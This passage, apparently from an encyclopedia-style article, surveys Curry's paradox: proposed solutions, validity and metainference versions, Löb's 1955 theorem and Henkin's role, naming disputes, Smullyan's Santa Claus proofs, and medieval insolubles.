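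Alfred Tarski's theory of truth has a similar effect. It arranges languages in levels and lets "true" apply only to sentences of lower levels, so no sentence can ascribe truth to itself. Such theories deal with Curry's paradox and the Liar in the same way, without requiring changes to the rules for "if". But they give up the naive view, which is a larger loss for truth than for sets, because people talk about the truth of their own and each other's sentences without assigning levels to them.

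Giving up contraction is the most common approach among those who keep the naive view, and there is good evidence that it can work for sets. Akama (1996), in *Curry's paradox in contractionless constructive logic*, proved that a naive principle for sets is consistent in one logic without contraction. But dropping contraction is not always enough. John Slaney showed in 1989 that the relevance logic RWX, which also lacks contraction, cannot support a nontrivial theory with Curry sentences.

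Logicians disagree about where the derivation of contraction goes wrong. Elia Zardini and others count each use of a supposition separately. Line 3 of Fitch's argument uses the supposition C ∈ C twice, once directly and once through line 2. On their view, P follows from two copies of the supposition, and conditional proof can remove only one.

*Two flavors of Curry's paradox* (Beall and Murzi, 2011) quotes Hartry Field, who finds this "radical" and hard to get his head around. He accepts that P follows from the supposition and rejects conditional proof instead. Some who reject conditional proof appeal to impossible worlds, where the laws of logic are different. We seem to need such worlds anyway to make sense of "if intuitionistic logic is correct, then double negation elimination is invalid". P may follow from A in every possible world while "if A then P" fails because of an impossible world.

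Surprisingly, Field's option seems to conflict with the idea that valid arguments preserve truth. Modus ponens is a valid argument from "A, and if A then B" to B. If valid arguments preserve truth, it seems we may assert "if A, and if A then B, then B". But Meyer, Routley and Dunn used this law to derive the paradox without contraction. Field and Jc Beall therefore deny that all valid arguments preserve truth in this sense.

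A more recent strategy is to give up modus ponens. Ellie Ripley argued in 2013 that one can accept every step of the paradox except the last. On this view, it is incoherent to reject the Curry sentence, and also incoherent to accept it while rejecting P. It does not follow that one must accept P, because one can reject P and neither accept nor reject the Curry sentence. For the same reason, a conclusion that follows from a theorem need not be a theorem. This is hard to believe, although Ripley can reply that exceptions arise only with paradoxical sentences.

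Restall (2008), in *Curry's Revenge*, thinks that solutions with a non-classical logic are much harder to give than they look. If the usual rules for "and" and "or" hold, the (possibly infinite) disjunction of all the statements that yield P when combined with A behaves like "if A then P" and obeys both modus ponens and contraction. So a solution has to choose a well-behaved "if" and also explain why nobody can define a badly behaved one from other materials.

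### Sentences about validity

Beall and Murzi give a version of the paradox that doesn't use "if". Let V be the sentence "The argument from V to P is valid." Suppose V. Then the argument from V to P is valid and its premise holds, so P. We have derived P from V, so the argument from V to P is valid. That is V itself, so V holds, and therefore P.

Rejecting conditional proof for "if" is not enough to block this argument. One would also have to hold that P follows from V but that it is not true to say so, which is much harder to accept than an exception for "if". Beall and Murzi take the paradox as a reason to consider changing the general rules for what follows from what, for instance by counting how often one uses a supposition. Roy Cook disputes that logical validity gives rise to a paradox here. One reason for doubt is that the derivation relies on V being a particular sentence, which is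 not a truth of logic. But there are broader notions of validity, such as what follows given the facts about a language, and this reply does not cover all of them.

Another response is to divide validity into levels. John Myhill proposed something similar for implication in 1975. A level-1 conditional can record a derivation that uses the rules for level-0 conditionals, but not the rules for its own level. Akama and Miyamoto apply this to Fitch's set C. If C is defined with a level-0 conditional, the argument proves only a level-1 conditional, so it does not show that C is a member of C.

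According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's June 2026 revision, the current dispute concerns metainferences, which are inferences from inferences to inferences. For example, if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Some logicians introduce a separate predicate for valid metainferences, another for the level above, and so on. In a 2023 thesis, Brian Porter constructed a Curry paradox for the first of these predicates that no earlier solution resolves, including those that change the rules for what follows from what. The construction also works at the higher levels.

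Eduardo Barrio and Edson Bezerra (2024) and Federico Pailos (2025) have since examined which solutions treat all the levels alike. How much this matters is disputed. In *What are metainferences?*, Alvarez Lisboa (2025) identifies metainferences with the patterns of reasoning that logicians use, and concedes that this makes logics built on metainferences somewhat less interesting than has been claimed.

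## Löb's version of 1955 and the names of the paradox

Five months after Geach's article, much the same sentence appeared at the end of a paper on arithmetic by Martin Löb, a German mathematician at the University of Leeds. Löb wrote the paper to answer a question that the American logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952.

### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence of 1931 is equivalent to its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, cannot prove this sentence, although one can see from outside the theory that it is true. In the June 1952 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Henkin asked whether a formula that instead expresses its own provability is provable or independent, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute it.

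If Gödel's sentence were provable, it would be false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove it. This argument does not settle whether Henkin's sentence is provable, because that sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and both possibilities seem coherent.

Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest why Henkin did not ask whether the sentence might be refutable. A system that refuted it would prove that some formula is unprovable. Since an inconsistent system proves every formula, the system would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown a consistent system cannot do.

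Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Henkin suggested two simple examples, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes. The first is the predicate "is provable or has code number q", where q is the code number of the sentence that applies this predicate to q. That sentence is trivially provable, because its second alternative holds. The second is the predicate "is provable and does not have code number q", with q chosen in the same way, and it produces a sentence that the system refutes. Both predicates still apply to exactly the provable sentences, because the sentence added by the first is provable and the sentence excluded by the second is not.

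In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "is provable or is equal to q" expresses a different proposition from "is provable", even if the two apply to the same things. He wanted to know about the standard formula, which expresses that some number codes a proof, and Kreisel had left that case open.

### Löb's theorem

The answer came in Löb (1955), *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. The journal received the paper on April 19, 1954, and published it in June 1955, on pages 115 to 118. Henkin's sentence is provable, and this follows from a more general theorem:

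> If a system proves "if S is provable, then S", it proves S.

Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to "H is provable". The system therefore proves "if H is provable, then H", and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Write □S for the standard arithmetical formula that expresses that S is provable in the system. Löb listed five conditions on this formula, four of them from the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, the book that Curry had cited in 1942. Halbach and Visser note that the proof needs only three:

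1. If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
2. The system proves □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B). In words, if an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent.
3. The system proves □A ⊃ □□A. In words, if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Now suppose that the system proves □S ⊃ S. Gödel's method yields a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L ⊃ S, "if L is provable, then S". The system can then prove each of these lines:

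1. L ⊃ (□L ⊃ S), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □L ⊃ □(□L ⊃ S), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □L ⊃ (□□L ⊃ □S), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □L ⊃ □S, because □L implies □□L by condition 3.
5. □L ⊃ S, from line 4 and the hypothesis □S ⊃ S.
6. L, from line 5 by the other half of the equivalence.
7. □L, from line 6 by condition 1.
8. S, by modus ponens from lines 5 and 7.

Line 4 contains the contraction. It uses □L twice, once directly and once to obtain □□L, and merges the two uses into a single condition.

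The theorem is surprising because □S ⊃ S looks like a modest claim. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are sound, whatever the system proves is true, so □S ⊃ S is true for every S. But the system can prove □S ⊃ S only when it can prove S itself, and then □S ⊃ S follows from S alone. If S is 0 = 1, □S ⊃ S amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which means that the system is consistent. A system that proves this claim also proves 0 = 1, and this is Gödel's theorem about consistency proofs. Gödel had pointed out in 1933 that, for this reason, no such system can prove □S ⊃ S for every S, and Löb found exactly which cases it can prove.

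### The sentence about truth

After the proof, Löb remarked that his method "leads to a new derivation of paradoxes in natural language". The derivation uses a sentence B, "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any sentence and plays the part of P. It follows the same six steps as the argument about Fitch's set, with "B is true" in place of "C ∈ C". Löb covered the first four steps with the words "we easily see". They establish that if B is true, so is A. That conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true.

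Löb added that the derivation does not use the word "not", so one can use it to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no symbol for negation. Curry had done this in the same journal thirteen years earlier. Löb listed only four works, by Gödel, Henkin, Hilbert and Bernays, and Kreisel, and did not mention Curry.

Löb did not claim the paradox for himself. A footnote to both the derivation and the remark about "not" reads "At the referee's suggestion." Another footnote credits the referee with the general form of the theorem, as an earlier version of the paper had dealt only with Henkin's problem. Albert Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee had been, and Kreisel answered that it must have been Henkin. Visser then asked Henkin, who confirmed it, so both the general theorem and the paradox were Henkin's suggestions. The evidence is Henkin's recollection and not a document from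 1954, but he was the obvious person to judge a solution to his own problem, and there is no evident reason to doubt him.

The footnote also shows that the paper's date of receipt, April 1954, doesn't establish that Löb came before Geach, since the referee can only have made the suggestion after the journal had the paper. Geach was first in print, in January 1955, and he knew that his argument was related to Curry's.

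In a 1978 remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan van Benthem called the relation between Gödel's and Löb's work a "strange anti-parallel". Gödel obtained a theorem by replacing truth with provability in a paradox about truth, whereas Löb started with a theorem about provability and arrived at a paradox about truth.

### Why one argument is a theorem and the other a paradox

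Löb's eight-line proof becomes a version of Curry's paradox if □ means "is true" instead of "is provable". On the naive view, truth satisfies all three conditions. It also satisfies the hypothesis, since "if S is true, then S" holds for every S. The proof then establishes every S, so the system is trivial.

With provability, the hypothesis □S ⊃ S is usually missing. The three conditions do not yield it, and a consistent system cannot prove it when S is unprovable. The argument therefore stops at line 4, □L ⊃ □S, which is harmless because it means only that if L is provable, so is S.

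The two arguments also apply the principle to different sentences. The paradox uses it to pass from "B is true" to B, so it must hold for the self-referring sentence. Löb's proof applies it only to S, which may be an ordinary statement about numbers, and relies on conditions 2 and 3 for the remaining steps. Because the proof never assumes □L ⊃ L, the theorem needs a hypothesis only about S.

All of this concerns provability in one particular system. "Provable" in the everyday sense, meaning that some correct argument could establish the claim, behaves much more like "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "knowable" and informal provability plausibly obey two rules, which are enough for a paradox. Whatever is knowable is true, and whatever one has proved is knowable. The paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is knowable, then P". If we suppose that the sentence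 is knowable, then it is true, and P follows from the sentence and the supposition together. This proves the sentence itself without the supposition, so the sentence is knowable, and P follows.

Graham Priest, in an essay for *Inference* (2021), thinks that the usual account overlooks a difficulty. Those who restrict the naive view of truth hold that some sentences of the form "if S is true, then S" (and its converse) are not true. But every sentence of the form □S ⊃ S is true, and merely unprovable. An axiom system for arithmetic should capture the truths of arithmetic, so Priest wants one that also proves all sentences of this form. Löb's proof must fail in that system, or the system would be trivial.

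Priest's preferred candidates are arithmetics that tolerate contradictions. Mathematicians usually read "if A then B" as "not A, or B". If A is both true and false, "not A, or B" is true even when B is not, so modus ponens fails. Some of these systems prove everything that is true of the ordinary numbers, including every □S ⊃ S, without proving every sentence. They also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. This is a serious drawback, and someone who accepts Gödel's incompleteness theorem need not accept it, because the theorem already implies that a consistent system must miss some truths of arithmetic, and the unprovable cases of □S ⊃ S can be among them. Priest noted that nobody yet knew whether Henkin's sentence is provable in the inconsistent arithmetics.

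### Curry's paradox, Löb's paradox

The name "Curry's paradox" appears to start with Fitch's 1952 textbook, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Geach wrote of "the Curry paradox in set theory" in 1955, and Prior used the name in a title later that year. Curry and his coauthors preferred "the generalized Russell paradox" in 1972. That name suits the version with predicates, since Russell's paradox is the special case in which P is an absurdity, but it suits the version with a sentence about its own truth less well.

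The name "Löb's paradox" came later, and its history is muddled. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the name to *Computability and Logic*, a textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey, which it dates to 1989. By its account, they gave what is in effect Prior's version, credited neither Prior nor Curry, and noted the similarity to the proof of Löb's theorem. The entry says that "subsequent authors" then used the name, notably Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy in *The Liar*, but it dates that book to 1984, five years before the textbook.

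Even with the dates corrected, *The Liar* (1987) came out two years before the textbook's 1989 edition. But that was the third edition, and the first appeared in 1974. Barwise and Etchemendy may have known the argument from an earlier edition, in which case the entry has the right order but the wrong dates. It is only a guess that they took the name from the textbook's comparison with Löb's theorem.

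The name "Löb's paradox" usefully points to Löb's theorem, but it is weak as a claim about discovery. Curry had the argument for formal systems in 1942, Geach was the first to publish the version for sentences, and Löb credited the referee, Henkin. "Henkin's paradox" would be a fairer name for the version that came out of the refereeing.

The name is still in use. *Löb's Paradox* (2022), on the curiosities website Futility Closet, calls it "a paradox by the German mathematician Martin Löb" and cites a 2001 article by Lan Wen in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*, but doesn't mention Curry. A 2013 post on the same site, which doesn't mention Curry either, presented the argument with a claim about Santa Claus as P and credited it to the logician Raymond Smullyan.

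### Santa Claus

In *What Is the Name of This Book?* (1978), Smullyan gives three joke proofs that Santa Claus exists and describes them as variants of a method "derived from J. Barkley Rosser" for proving anything. The second proof uses the sentence "If this sentence is true then Santa Claus exists", which he ascribes to Rosser.

In the first proof, one logician remarks that Santa Claus exists, "if I am not mistaken". A second logician agrees that Santa Claus exists if the first is not mistaken. But then the remark was correct, so the first logician was not mistaken, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

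The third proof uses the sentence "This sentence is false and Santa Claus does not exist", and Smullyan leaves the details to the reader. The sentence cannot be true, because then it would be false. So it is false, which makes its first half true. Since the whole conjunction is false, its second half must be false, so Santa Claus exists. Unlike Löb's version, this proof depends on negation.

Smullyan holds that such sentences are not meaningful because they are not "well-grounded". On his account, one must understand a sentence before one can understand what it is for it to be true. But to understand "This sentence is true", one would first have to understand what it is for that sentence to be true, so one can never begin. Curry, by contrast, had considered his term HH meaningful, although it does not denote a proposition. Smullyan's explanation also does not apply to Löb's L, which is a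 formula about numbers and has a definite meaning.

It is unclear whether the Santa Claus sentence first appeared in print in 1978. The 1974 edition of Boolos and Jeffrey's textbook would be earlier if it already had the example. If Smullyan is right about Rosser, logicians were probably telling the joke before anyone printed it, but Smullyan gives no reference or date. The example is now used to teach Löb's theorem. The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces the theorem's proof with "a clever proof that Santa Claus exists" and invites readers who dislike that conclusion to substitute another.

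### Two confusions

An entry on the dictionary site Slovaronline reports that people sometimes attribute the paradox to Kleene and Rosser. Their 1935 contradiction prompted Curry's work, but it is a version of Richard's paradox and contains no sentence of the form "if this is true, then P". The mistake is easy to make because Curry reused the title of their paper. Smullyan may have encouraged it by crediting Rosser, but he credited Rosser alone, with a sentence about Santa Claus.

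The name "Curry's paradox" also causes confusion because it is shared by a puzzle that has nothing to do with Haskell Curry or logic. Paul Curry (1917–1986), a New York magician, invented the puzzle. One cuts up a figure and rearranges the pieces, and part of its area seems to vanish because the pieces do not fit together quite as they appear to.

### Medieval precursors

Medieval logicians wrote down sentences of this kind before any of the modern claimants. From the twelfth century on, they discussed the Liar and related paradoxes under the name "insolubles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles* credits them with discovering Curry's paradox and gives the example "If this conditional is true then a man is an ass." This is Löb's sentence with a stock absurdity for P, and it does not use the word "not".

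Albert of Saxony, a fourteenth-century logician, gave a version in contrapositive form: "If God exists then some conditional is false." He imagined that this was the only conditional. Suppose it is true. Then no conditional is false, so God does not exist. So if the conditional is true, God does not exist, and hence if God exists, the conditional is false. But that is what the conditional states, so it is true, and God does not exist. Six centuries later, the atheist's sentence in Prior's pair had the same effect as Albert's.

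Jean Buridan, another logician of that century, argued for the opposite conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* reports his proof, which uses the two sentences "God exists" and "None of the sentences in this pair is true." The second cannot be true, since it would then be untrue. So at least one of the pair is true, and it must be the first. This argument needs negation and has no "if", so it is related to Curry's paradox but is not an early case of it. On the page before the Santa Claus proofs, Smullyan uses the same device to prove that someone called Tweedledoo exists.

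Medieval logicians therefore have a good claim to the sentence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites studies of late scholastic examples. But they treated it as one insoluble among many, and according to the encyclopedia there is no sign that the insolubles gave them any sense of crisis. They had no formal systems for the argument to undermine. Curry's claim rests on using the sentence to prove a general theorem about such systems, which none of the older examples does.
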